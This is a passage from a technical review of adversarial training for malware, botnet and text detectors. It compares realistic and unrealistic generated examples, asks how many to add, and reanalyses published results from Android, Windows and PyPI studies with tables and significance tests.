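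Incorrect labels are a likely cause. TextFooler searches for a rewording that makes the classifier's prediction differ from the original label. If the rewording has also changed the correct answer, the new prediction may be right, and training on the original label then penalises it. DI had even fewer correct labels, at 39%, but it didn't select examples by whether they changed the classifier's prediction, so its label errors may have been less systematic. If this explanation is right, TextFooler failed partly because its examples didn't keep their meaning, and its results are weaker evidence on whether meaning-preserving examples also have to resemble human attacks.

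#### How many human attacks the generator needs

Sinha and colleagues trained DI on subsets of the first round to find out how many human attacks a generator needs. Each version then generated 10,000 examples for the classifier. The table again gives accuracy on human attacks, in percent.

| Human attacks used to train the generator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic examples | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
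| 100 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| 500 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
| 1,024 | 42.7 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| 2,048 | 43.2 | 33.2 | 36.5 |
| 8,192 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| 16,900 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.1 |

A generator trained on 100 attacks lowered the classifier's accuracy on every round. With about 1,000 attacks, accuracy improved on both later rounds, but avoiding a drop on the first round took about 8,000. The second-round figures rise and fall by several points, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row may not be comparable with the others, because Sinha and colleagues report the same three accuracies elsewhere for 850,000 generated examples.

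Every classifier in the table had already trained on all 16,900 first-round attacks, and only the generator used fewer. The results therefore don't show that 1,000 recorded attacks are enough to build a robust classifier. A company with only 1,000 recorded attacks in total would be in a worse position.

#### Measures that did not predict usefulness

Engineers would like to know whether a generator is any good before they retrain a detector on its output. They might check how many labels are correct, how often the examples fool the current model, or how closely the examples resemble real attacks. In this study, TextFooler beat DI on all three measures and was still much less useful:

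- 51% of TextFooler's labels were correct, compared with 39% of DI's.
- TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled the classifier 98% of the time, compared with 87% for DI's. Human attacks from the second round did so only 67% of the time.
- By an automatic measure of similarity between collections of text, TextFooler's examples were closer to the second-round attacks than DI's were.

TextFooler has an advantage in similarity because it leaves most of a human-written statement unchanged, so the result still reads much like human writing. But the second-round attacks used new statements, not old ones with a few words swapped, so TextFooler's text can be similar to them overall without containing the same trick.

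Sinha and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between any of the measures and accuracy after retraining. This is weak evidence that the measures are unrelated to accuracy, because they could compare only a handful of generators. With so few, even a correlation of −0.98, nearly the strongest possible, wasn't significant. The measures may be useful for comparing versions of one generator, but they are poor for choosing between different kinds of generator.

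### When cheap examples are enough

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects a detector against realistic attacks. It protected the detector fully in one task, partly in another and not at all in a third. The table gives the percentage of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly, and shows one of several tests for each task.

| Task and realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
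|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris dataset (FENCE) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Offensive tweets (TextFooler) | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Windows malware (AIMED) | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For botnets, the unrealistic attack was PGD, the multi-step gradient attack common in work on images. None of its examples obeyed the rules that real traffic must follow, while all of FENCE's did. Detectors trained on PGD examples still stopped every FENCE attack in all three botnet datasets, although ordinarily trained detectors already stopped 71% and 85% of them in the two datasets that the table omits. PGD training also reduced performance on unaltered traffic less than FENCE training did. On one dataset, AUROC was 80.0 out of 100 after ordinary training, 78.8 after PGD training and 71.9 after FENCE training.

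The perfect scores need some caution, because they count only disguised botnet traffic and come without a false positive rate.

For text, training on DeepWordBug's misspellings helped against TextFooler, but less than training on TextFooler itself. Training on misspellings also helped less than training on TextFooler against another attack, PWWS. On offensive tweets, accuracy against PWWS was 18.5% after ordinary training, 28.0% after training on misspellings and 45.0% after training on TextFooler. Training on TextFooler may have helped so much against PWWS because both attacks replace words with synonyms.

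For malware, the realistic attack (AIMED) edits a program, runs it to check that it still works, and keeps the variants that do best. Retraining the detector, a random forest, on the output of three unrealistic generators changed its accuracy against AIMED by less than one point in either direction. One of the three generators followed all the known rules about features but did no better than the other two.

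In the two cases where unrealistic examples fell short, using more of them didn't help. Quadrupling the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 had no visible effect. Text models trained on misspellings for 20 epochs instead of five never matched those trained on TextFooler examples for five.

#### Direction and distance

To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how realistic and unrealistic attacks change the same sample. If $r$ is the list of changes a realistic attack makes to the features and $u$ is the list an unrealistic one makes, their cosine similarity is

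$$\cos(r,u)=\frac{r\cdot u}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the two attacks push the features in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

The Base64 greeting shows why an impossible example can be useful. In suitably scaled units, encoding might change the file's length, readable words and imports by $r=(1,-2,1)$. An impossible example that only removes the words has $u=(0,-2,0)$, and its cosine similarity to the real disguise is 0.82. Training on it makes the detector rely less on readable words, which also helps against the real disguise. An example that only shortens the file has $u=(-2,0,0)$ and a similarity of −0.41, and it trains the detector on a change that encoding never makes.

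The researchers also measured how far each attack moves a sample:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,x')}{D(x,x_{\text{near}})}$$

Here $D$ is distance, $x$ is the original sample, $x'$ is the disguised one, and $x_{\text{near}}$ is the nearest original sample, typically benign, that the detector correctly places in the attacker's target class. A value of 1 means that $x'$ is as far from $x$ as $x_{\text{near}}$ is.

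| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware examples that took little compute to generate moved only slightly, and in a different direction. For botnets, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from a port that botnets often use. PGD also made small changes to every other feature it could modify.

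The two text attacks matched each other in direction and distance better than the botnet attacks did, but training on the misspelled examples still gave only partial protection, so direction and distance don't explain everything. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the misspelled examples were bunched together in the model's internal representation, while TextFooler's were more spread out. The misspellings therefore didn't cover many of the regions where a realistic attack could fall.

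The malware result is also weaker evidence against unrealistic examples than it looks. A random forest has no gradient, so the researchers generated the PGD examples against a separate neural network. An unrealistic generator that made much larger changes might have done better. Training on AIMED examples may also have succeeded partly because the detector learned to recognise AIMED's output, since AIMED changed 266 features in every example and the researchers applied it only to malware. They didn't test the retrained detector against a second realistic attack.

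### When realistic examples are too narrow

Bostani and colleagues used a second realistic attack, which exposed a serious weakness in realistic training. Their study, revised in November 2025, introduces Rubik, a framework for varying the data, features, detector type and attack separately. They trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors over six months.

The comparison of realistic and unrealistic training used about 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018, a tenth of them malicious. It involved four attacks:

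- **PK-Greedy** is realistic and has full knowledge of the detector, which it uses to pick edits that add influential benign features.
- **EvadeDroid** is realistic and sees only the detector's decisions.
- **PGD** and **JSMA** are unrealistic and use gradients to change feature values directly. PGD's examples usually fool the detector with more confidence than JSMA's.

The researchers described each app in two ways. The sparse representation used 10,000 features, most of them absent from any given app. The dense representation used 379 features, which are present much more often.

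The table gives results for a neural network. The percentages are the robustness gained from adversarial training, so they exclude attacks that the ordinary detector already resisted. The limit on changed features was the same in training and testing. Only rows with the same features and limit are directly comparable.

| Features | Limit on changes | Training attack | Against PK-Greedy | Against EvadeDroid |
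|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 50 | PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| Sparse | 50 | JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| Sparse | 50 | PGD | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Sparse | 80 | EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Sparse | 80 | JSMA | 36.3 | 50.9 |
| Dense | 90 | PK-Greedy | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| Dense | 90 | JSMA | 47.8 | 61.0 |
| Dense | 50 | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| Dense | 50 | JSMA | 51.2 | 65.4 |

On sparse features, training on PK-Greedy protected well against PK-Greedy but hardly at all against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA, whose examples may not match any possible app, protected against both. Training on EvadeDroid worked even less well than training on PK-Greedy. It gave no protection against PK-Greedy and less protection against EvadeDroid than training on JSMA did.

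#### The role of the features

On dense features, EvadeDroid went from the worst training attack to the best. The attack and the type of detector stayed the same, so realism can't explain the change.

Bostani and colleagues counted how often each attack changed each feature. With dense features, the ones EvadeDroid changed during training overlapped heavily with the ones that both realistic attacks changed during testing. JSMA's changes overlapped with them too. This overlap is plausible because fifty changes can reach 13% of the 379 dense features but only 0.5% of the 10,000 sparse ones. Two attacks on the sparse representation can easily change different features, so a detector trained on one may learn nothing about the features the other changes.

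The researchers also suggest that working without information about the detector helped EvadeDroid on dense features. Its search was more or less random, while an attack that follows the detector's gradient may keep exploiting the same few weaknesses.

#### The role of the model

Training on unrealistic attacks did little harm to the neural network's performance on unaltered apps. On sparse features, its F1 score was 88.9 after ordinary training and between 89.0 and 89.7 after training on JSMA, PGD or PK-Greedy attacks with up to 50 changes.

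The results were much worse for a linear detector. With up to 100 changes, PGD training gave it 46.1% robustness against PK-Greedy and 49.0% against EvadeDroid, but cut its F1 score from 86.1 to 72.6. PK-Greedy training kept the score at 85.1 but gave only 9.7% robustness against PK-Greedy and 0.6% against EvadeDroid. JSMA training, which was very useful for the neural network, gave 0.4% against each attack.

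Bostani and colleagues think impossible examples blur the boundary between the classes in places where no real app could be. A neural network can bend its boundary around those places, but a linear detector has to move the whole boundary, so it misclassifies real apps. For linear detectors, they recommend avoiding unrealistic examples, or at least keeping the changes small or using low-confidence examples.

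Training on realistic examples consistently did little damage to any detector's performance on unaltered apps. That advantage is more reliable than any gain in robustness. The results of Lucas and colleagues fit this pattern, since training on their broken "Greedy" programs protected against all three working attacks but lowered recall by ten points.

Training on realistic attacks can still harm a detector. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, adversarial training on source data with an attack that edits program files gave only marginal protection and badly damaged detection on unaltered programs. The undefended detector already resisted that attack surprisingly well, so training may have had little protection to add.

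#### Changing the adversarial fraction

Bostani and colleagues also varied the adversarial fraction, which they define as the percentage of malware samples in each epoch available for adversarial training. They raised it from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, with up to 50 changed features per sample, and tested the detectors against both realistic attacks. The training examples came only from PGD and JSMA.

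The neural network often became more robust as the fraction rose, with little loss of performance on unaltered apps. The linear detector also became much more robust, exceeding 60% on sparse features after PGD training, but its performance on unaltered apps fell sharply. The researchers advise starting with a small fraction and increasing it while tracking both robustness and performance on unaltered apps. For linear detectors, they advise against going to 100%.

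This appears to contradict Dyrmishi and colleagues, who found that increasing the number of unrealistic examples made no difference. The results probably differ because of what the detectors learned from the examples. Android detectors trained on PGD or JSMA examples often became more robust to realistic attacks, so training on more of them could strengthen that effect, whereas the unrealistic Windows examples had no such effect to begin with.

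The sweep can't show how many realistic examples a detector needs, because Bostani and colleagues kept the fraction of these at 50% to limit computing time. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid originally needed more than 200 seconds per example. The researchers cut this to about one second by calculating in advance how each possible edit changes the features, much as Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited reports instead of programs. Even so, one epoch of training a neural network on PK-Greedy examples could take 15 hours.

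### When each side is right

Unrealistic examples that are easy to generate can be enough if they change the features that real attackers change, in the same direction and by a large enough amount. Their labels must also be correct, and the detector must be flexible enough to learn from them without misclassifying ordinary inputs. The botnet detectors and the Android neural network came close to meeting these conditions.

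Realistic examples are worth the extra effort when easier-to-make ones miss the relevant features, as they apparently did for the antivirus component and the Windows malware detector. They are also the safer choice for a linear detector that must keep working on undisguised samples. But even examples that are working, plausible files protect against new attacks only to the extent that those attacks change the same features.

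An engineer can investigate this before generating a full realistic training set. A few hundred realistic examples are enough to check whether a faster, less realistic generator changes the same features. A small training run on the less realistic examples also helps, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found that examples which didn't help at a small scale didn't help at a larger one either. If the engineer has a thousand or more recorded attacks, a generator that imitates them may work better than either kind of example, although the evidence for that comes from work on text.

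The final test needs at least two realistic attacks, one of them not used in training. On sparse Android features, a detector trained on PK-Greedy scored 63.6% against PK-Greedy, and one trained on JSMA scored 59.3%. An engineer who ran only that test would have preferred the PK-Greedy detector, but against EvadeDroid it scored 0.3%, while the JSMA detector scored 48.4%.

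## How many adversarial examples to add

Once a generator works, making more examples takes only computing time, and engineers have to decide how many to use. Published results seem to disagree widely. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) found that retraining on 250 adversarial examples could leave an Android malware detector easier to fool than retraining on 100. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) list image classifiers that get much of their robustness from 50 million generated images.

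These studies differ in their data, their models, and what they increased. "More examples" can mean more distinct examples, a larger share of training spent on them, or a higher weight for each one in the loss.

### Count, share and weight

Suppose engineers have $N$ plain samples and $M$ generated examples, and the generated ones make up a share $q$ of the samples drawn during training. If each generated example counts $w$ times as much as a plain sample, the generated examples' influence on the average loss is

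$$I = \frac{wq}{wq + (1-q)}.$$

Adding the examples directly to the training set gives $q = M/(M+N)$ and $w = 1$, so adding more of them also increases their influence. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the share $q$ or reducing the weight $w$. The table compares four ways of training on 5,000 plain samples plus some generated ones, with 50,000 draws in total.

| Scheme | Distinct generated examples | Draws of each generated example | Draws of each plain sample | Influence of generated examples |
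|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 500 | 500 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1% |
| Add 2,500 | 2,500 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 33.3% |
| Add 2,500, share fixed at 9.1% | 2,500 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 9.1% |
| Add 2,500, each with weight 0.2 | 2,500 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.1% |

Increasing the examples from 500 to 2,500 without any other adjustment changes every column. Keeping their share constant or reducing their weight lets the model train on five times as many distinct examples without giving them more total influence. Weights also work for detectors built from decision trees, which usually train on the whole dataset at once instead of in batches.

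*Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, a 2025 paper on finding objects in images, sets the number of synthetic images separately from their share of each training batch. Its experiments used ten synthetic images per real one, but each batch was half real on average. With that share held fixed, performance rose steadily as the number of synthetic images grew.

*Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) instead kept the total at 1.3 million images and replaced varying shares of the real images with generated ones. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped by 15% as the generated share went from three quarters to all of the training set. A measure of robustness to unusual images rose throughout, so the best share depended on whether the goal was accuracy or robustness.

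Most malware studies simply add the adversarial examples to the training set. If the generator disguises only malware, an experiment that increases the number of examples also increases at least three other things: the size of the training set, the proportion of it that is malicious, and the proportion of malware that is obfuscated.

### A sweep on malicious Python packages

Montaruli and colleagues varied how many adversarial examples they added to the training data. Their results are unusually informative because they tested the detectors on real uploads to PyPI as well as on a benchmark. Their detector uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Its features include counts of security-related function calls, suspicious sequences of calls, and signs of obfuscation.

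The generator rewrites a malicious package's source code without changing what it does, for example by encoding text, renaming things or adding unused code. It tries different combinations and keeps changes that lower the detector's score. For adversarial retraining, the researchers ran the generator on the malicious packages in the training set, added some of the results to the set and trained the detector again. They didn't rewrite any benign packages.

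The benchmark contains 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages, split into training and test sets in five ways. At a 1% false positive rate, the original detector's recall was 95.3% on ordinary test packages and 24.3% on disguised ones. After retraining, these figures were 95.6% and 86.8%. The generator produced new disguises against the retrained detector for this test, so the detector could not succeed just by recognising the ones that had fooled the original. But the new attack used the same transformations and search method, so the 86.8% recall is a result for known kinds of disguise.

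#### Results on real uploads

The researchers then tested the detectors on 122,398 releases that PyPI received over 80 days in late 2024, of which 354 were malicious. They took the labels from two databases of malicious packages and checked everything their detectors flagged. Malware that nobody found therefore counts as benign, so true recall may be lower than reported.

In this study, the adversarial fraction is the percentage of the available adversarial packages that the researchers added to the training set. The second column of the table is an estimate of the added packages' share of the whole training set, assuming one adversarial package for each malicious training package.

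| Adversarial fraction | Approximate share of training set | Malicious releases caught, of 354 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 0% | 242 | 68.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 223 | 63.0% |
| 20% | 9% | 246 | 69.5% |
| 30% | 13% | 226 | 63.8% |
| 40% | 16% | 231 | 65.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 237 | 66.9% |
| 60% | 23% | 226 | 63.8% |
| 70% | 25% | 239 | 67.5% |
| 80% | 28% | 227 | 64.1% |
| 90% | 30% | 220 | 62.1% |
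| 100% | 33% | 146 | 41.2% |

Every detector wrongly flagged between 1,210 and 1,220 benign releases, so different false positive rates can't explain the differences in recall.

Montaruli and colleagues chose 20% because it gave the best recall, and they warn that adding too many adversarial packages reduces performance. The table is weak evidence for 20% in particular, because it was the only one of ten augmented settings to beat the baseline, and 10% and 30% did much worse. There is no obvious reason why both should hurt performance if 20% helps.

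Chance could produce this pattern. The nine settings from 10% to 90% caught 231 malicious releases on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. If they differed only by chance, we would expect the best to catch about 243. The best setting, 20%, caught 246. The researchers also chose this setting using the same releases on which they reported its performance, so 246 is probably somewhat optimistic.

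#### Volume and difficulty

The collapse at 100% is far too large to be that kind of chance variation, but the number of examples may not be the cause. The researchers ranked the adversarial packages by the detector's score and added them from highest to lowest. The first packages added still looked malicious to the detector despite their disguises, but later ones looked increasingly benign, so the added packages became harder to detect as their number grew.

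Volume alone is unlikely to explain the drop in detections. Going from 90% to 100% added roughly 255 packages and raised the adversarial share of the training set by only about two percentage points, but the number of malicious releases caught fell from 220 to 146.

Those last packages may have looked so much like benign ones that the detector could only learn their labels by also scoring real benign packages higher. That would raise the threshold and lower recall on ordinary malware. Harder training attacks can also lower accuracy on their own. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), accuracy on unaltered files fell from 97% to below 90% when the training attack could change 15 bytes instead of 10.

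The ranking also means that the 20% setting used the least successful disguises. The baseline still caught 24.3% of the disguised test packages, so if the training packages had similar scores, it already caught nearly all of the top 20%. Surprisingly, training on these raised recall on freshly disguised packages to 86.8%. They may have helped because a disguise can lower a package's score a lot without pushing it below the threshold, and such a package still adds to the loss.

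Two experiments could separate the effect of volume from that of difficulty. In one, the engineers add packages in random order, so average difficulty stays the same as the number grows. In the other, they always add 500 packages but take them from the top, middle or bottom of the ranking. They could also add all the packages with a weight of 0.2, which would keep the full range of disguises while giving them about as much influence as the 20% setting does.

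### Did plain packages pay for the improvement?

Montaruli and colleagues describe adversarial training as double-edged because the retrained detector found more obfuscated packages but slightly fewer plain ones. They suggest that the training may make the detector overfit to obfuscated packages. They report their totals in enough detail to check how much evidence supports this.

The baseline and the detector retrained at 20% together found 254 malicious packages, 66 of them obfuscated. The retrained detector found 65 of those 66 and the baseline found 59, so the baseline missed 7 that the other found and the retrained detector missed 1.

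That leaves $254 - 66 = 188$ plain packages. The baseline found $242 - 59 = 183$ of them and the retrained detector found $246 - 65 = 181$. So the retrained detector found five that the baseline missed, and missed seven that the baseline found.

| Malicious packages | Both detectors | Only the retrained detector | Only the baseline | McNemar $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated | 58 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
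| Plain | 176 | 5 | 7 | 0.77 |
| All | 234 | 12 | 8 | 0.50 |

The last column comes from McNemar's exact test, which compares two detectors on the same samples. It ignores the packages that both detectors caught or both missed, since these don't favour either one. If the detectors are equally good, each remaining package is like a coin toss. With $n$ disagreements, of which the less successful detector won $k$, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

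$$p = \frac{2}{2^{n}}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}.$$

For obfuscated packages, $n = 8$ and $k = 1$, so $p = 2(1+8)/256 \approx 0.07$. For plain packages, $n = 12$ and $k = 5$, so $p \approx 0.77$.

The improvement on obfuscated packages is suggestive, but the reported decline on plain ones is a net difference of two packages out of 188. The original and retrained detectors disagreed on twelve plain packages, and equally good detectors with that many disagreements would differ by at least two about three quarters of the time. Twelve disagreements are also too few to rule out a modest effect, so the result doesn't show that retraining is harmless. With that many disagreements, a 95% confidence interval for the net change runs from a gain of about five plain packages to a loss of about eight.

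Even 0.07 probably overstates the evidence for an improvement. The test treats packages as independent, but attackers often upload many versions of the same malware. In a later set of uploads, Montaruli and colleagues traced 87 of the 92 malicious packages their final detector caught to 22 campaigns. Packages in a campaign had the same or almost the same malicious code and usually appeared within a few days of each other. The seven extra obfuscated packages could therefore come from one or two attackers. Choosing the best of ten settings before making the comparison also favours the retrained detector.

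### The later test

A second set of uploads gives a fairer test of the 20% setting, because the researchers had chosen that setting before running this test. The set contains 91,949 releases uploaded over 37 days from the end of March 2025, including 216 malicious ones. Montaruli and colleagues also tried adding the earlier PyPI uploads to the training data. The table shows the number of malicious releases caught at a 1% false positive rate.

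| Training data | Without adversarial packages | With adversarial packages |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 147 | 153 |
| Benchmark and earlier uploads | 167 | 180 |

Adding adversarial packages helped both times, which is stronger evidence for using them than the first set of uploads alone. The gain of six packages could still easily be luck. McNemar's test would give a $p$-value below 0.05 only if the retrained detector also caught every package that the baseline caught.

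The gain of 13 is more convincing, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many packages the detectors disagreed on, which the totals don't show. The $p$-value would be 0.007 if they disagreed on 21 packages, split 17 to 4, but about 0.07 if they disagreed on 45, split 29 to 16. Related packages would weaken the evidence here too.

Adding real uploads raised the number caught by 20, adding disguised packages raised it by 6, and adding both raised it by 33. An engineer with limited time should probably collect recent samples before disguising them.

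The gains may have been modest partly because real attackers used few of the generator's tricks. Of the 92 malicious packages that the final detector caught at a 0.1% false positive rate, 40 were obfuscated, and all 40 used Base64 or a similar encoding. Only one disguised the way it imported a module. In the first set of uploads, only 31 of the 254 packages used more than one kind of obfuscation. The generator combined several kinds, so adding more of its examples would mostly have trained the detector on disguises that were rare on PyPI.

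The benefit also depends on which features the detector already uses. Montaruli and colleagues repeated the first test with an older feature set that lacked the counts of function calls and many of the signs of obfuscation. With these features, retraining at 20% raised the number of malicious releases caught from 156 to 183, a gain of 27, compared with four in the first test. This comparison is cleaner in one respect, since the researchers had not picked 20% as the best setting for the older features. But switching to the newer features, without adding adversarial packages, raised the number caught from 156 to 242, a gain about three times as large.

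### An early warning about too many examples

Grosse and colleagues warned in 2016 that the number of adversarial examples should be chosen carefully. They used about 129,000 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and an attack that adds at most 20 entries to an app's manifest. After training a neural network, they made 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples and mixed them with benign apps, keeping the proportion of malware the same as in the original training batches. They then trained the network for one more epoch on this mixture.

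Before retraining, the attack succeeded on 73% of the malware correctly classified by a network trained on batches with 30% malware. Retraining on 100 adversarial examples reduced this to 67%, but retraining on 250 raised it to as much as 79%. A network trained on batches with 40% malware showed the same pattern. With 50% malware, however, only retraining on 250 examples helped, and it reduced the attack's success rate from 69% to 68%.

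Later papers have oversimplified the result. Podschwadt and Takabi, for example, summarise it as showing that more than 100 adversarial examples left the network more vulnerable, but they omit the network that needed 250.

The changes are also small compared with the variation between networks. Elsewhere in the same paper, Grosse and colleagues report a 63% success rate, before any retraining, against a network with the same design and the same proportion of malware (30%). The rate in the retraining experiment started at 73%, so a rise or fall of six points may not mean much.

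Even if the harm was real, the mixture of training data may have caused it, rather than the number of adversarial examples. The extra training used adversarial malware and benign apps but no plain malware, so nothing in that last epoch trained the network to keep detecting plain malware. Keeping the original malware in the mixture would have been a fairer test of the number of adversarial examples.

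It also seems unlikely that 250 is too many in general. It is less than 5% of the malware in the collection, and the Python detector trained on roughly 2,300 adversarial packages before its recall collapsed. Bostani and colleagues' Android neural network often kept getting more robust as the adversarial fraction approached 100%. Bostani and colleagues generated new attacks throughout training. Grosse and colleagues attacked only the original network, so even a larger batch of their examples could not cover mistakes that retraining introduced.

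### Millions of generated images

Researchers working on images have varied the number and share of examples over much wider ranges. In these studies, a generator produces new images for a separate attack to alter, rather than disguised copies of old ones.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added a million generated images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using several models trained only on the originals. They then varied the share of real images in each batch. Without generated images, their network classified 54.4% of attacked test images correctly. Adding images from a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, raised this to 60.7% with the best mix. Images from the weakest generator raised it only to 55.4%. The best share of real images differed between generators, because real images are more accurate but generated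 ones add more that is new.

They also trained networks on generated images alone and varied how many there were. More images generally helped with either of the two generators they tried, but the networks learned very different things from them:

| Source of the training images | Attacked images from the same generator | Attacked real images |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 64.2% | 58.4% |
| BigGAN | 95.0% | 43.3% |

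The network trained on BigGAN images resisted almost every attack on new BigGAN images but fewer than half of the attacks on real ones. It had overfitted to the generator, even though it had plenty of training images and Gowal and colleagues tested it on images it had not seen. Adding more BigGAN images would not have revealed or solved the problem.

#### Fixing the share as the count grows

Adding a million generated images to CIFAR-10 would make the training set 95% generated. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues (2023) used that many and got their best results when each batch was 70% generated and 30% real. Each real image therefore appeared almost nine times as often as each generated one. With more than a million generated images, they raised the generated share only to 80%, so the number of generated images could grow many times over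 without the real images losing much influence.

Huang and colleagues report results for the same training method with up to 50 million images. The figures below exclude their addition to the method, which raised robust accuracy by about a point or less.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
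| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 92.2% | 66.4% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |

Doubling the training time with the same million images raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Using 20 million images and tripling the training time raised it by 3.4 points. Most of that gain probably came from the new images, although longer training may help more when there are more images. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose.

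In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the value of additional images more cleanly. They generated enough images that no network trained on the same one twice, so a larger training set always meant more distinct images.

The best share also depends on the amount of real data and the size of the model. On ImageNet, which has over a million real images, Gowal and colleagues kept 80% of the training data real. Five million generated images raised a large network's robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3%, but a smaller network improved by only 0.2 points.

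These shares are a poor guide for malware detectors. A good image generator is designed to match real images, so its output can make up most of a batch without changing the task much. A generator of disguised malware is designed to make files that differ from the malware in the training set. If 80% of a detector's training data is disguised, training fits it to a setting where most files are disguised.

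### When more examples stop helping

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, give a mathematical account of why adding generated data can either help or hurt. They put an upper limit on how much worse a trained classifier can be than the best one of its kind. Two of the terms in that limit, slightly simplified, are

$$\frac{2r}{1+r}\,d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+r)\,n}}.$$

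Here $n$ is the number of real samples and $r$ is the number of generated samples per real one. The distance $d$ between the real and generated distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. It is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they never overlap. The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The first term is the error from training on data that isn't quite real, and it grows with $r$. The second is the error from a limited sample, and it shrinks as $r$ grows. With 5,000 real samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.024. Adding eight generated samples per real one cuts it to 0.008, a reduction of 0.016. The first term is then $1.78d$, so $d$ has to be below about 0.009 for the sum of the two terms to fall. This calculation ignores the other terms and the constants, but it shows how closely generated data may have to match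 real data when real data is already plentiful.

For disguised malware, $d$ is a poor guide. If every generated file ends with an empty comment line and no real file does, $d$ is 1, the worst possible value, even though the line does no harm if the detector ignores it. Also, the distance that matters is the distance to future attacks, and disguised files may be closer to those than the original malware is.

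Kua and Song use the formula to explain trends, not to predict accuracy. They trained four kinds of classifier on six image datasets, with 0.2 to 8 generated images per real one. Accuracy on unaltered images rose in some cases and fell in others. On five of the six datasets, generators whose output differed more from the real data tended to help less. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) found something similar with 500 real images and up to nine generated images per real one. More real images consistently improved accuracy, but the effect of mixing in generated ones depended on their quality.

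Kua and Song trained for a fixed number of epochs, so a larger training set also meant more updates to the model, a complication that applies to many neural network detectors. When they added the same number of cropped, flipped or otherwise altered real images instead, they got most of the largest gains without a generative model. Engineers who vary the number of adversarial examples should therefore include a comparison that uses simple copies of the plain samples and the same number of updates. Otherwise they may credit the generator with an improvement that came from longer training.

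### A few wrong labels can outweigh thousands of examples

The number of examples matters much less if some are mislabelled. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) deliberately added adversarial malware labelled as benign to a detector's training data. These files made up 0.5% of the data, but the share of adversarial malware that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

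Engineers could make the same mistake by accident. Many malware datasets take their labels from antivirus engines, which a good disguise also fools. If a pipeline labels generated files the same way, the best-disguised malware is the most likely to be labelled "benign". Each generated file should keep its seed's label, provided the engineers have checked that the disguise didn't break the file.

The effect of adding a given number of examples can also depend on their class. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) added up to 15,000 adversarial files to a malware detector's training data and measured detection at fixed false positive rates. Adversarial benign files lowered the detection rate by 0.96 to 2.19 percentage points more than adversarial malware did. The experiment tested poisoning, so it isn't a reason to leave adversarial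 benign files out of training. But an engineer who adds both kinds should vary their numbers separately, because varying only the total can hide harm from one kind.

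## What kinds of diversity help

Two training sets of 10,000 obfuscated files can differ greatly in how much a detector can learn from them. One might contain 10,000 malicious programs, each obfuscated once, while the other contains a single program that the same script obfuscated 10,000 times. Four things can vary in such a set, and varying each one protects against a different kind of overfitting.

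| What varies | Overfitting it can reduce | Problem that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Memorising individual malicious samples | Every example may follow the same template |
| Transformations | Learning one template or one family of attacks | The generator may leave its marks on all its output |
| Generators | Relying on one generator's marks or blind spots | Similar generators may share marks and blind spots |
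| Benign material | Treating obfuscation, or an accident of data collection, as proof of malice | The detector may still miss new disguises |

Jia and Liang's reading model was trained on misleading sentences that each had a different seed, but it still learned the template. Lucas and colleagues found that training on three kinds of malware attack gave better overall protection than training on one, though with some loss of recall.

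### Why variants of one seed count for less

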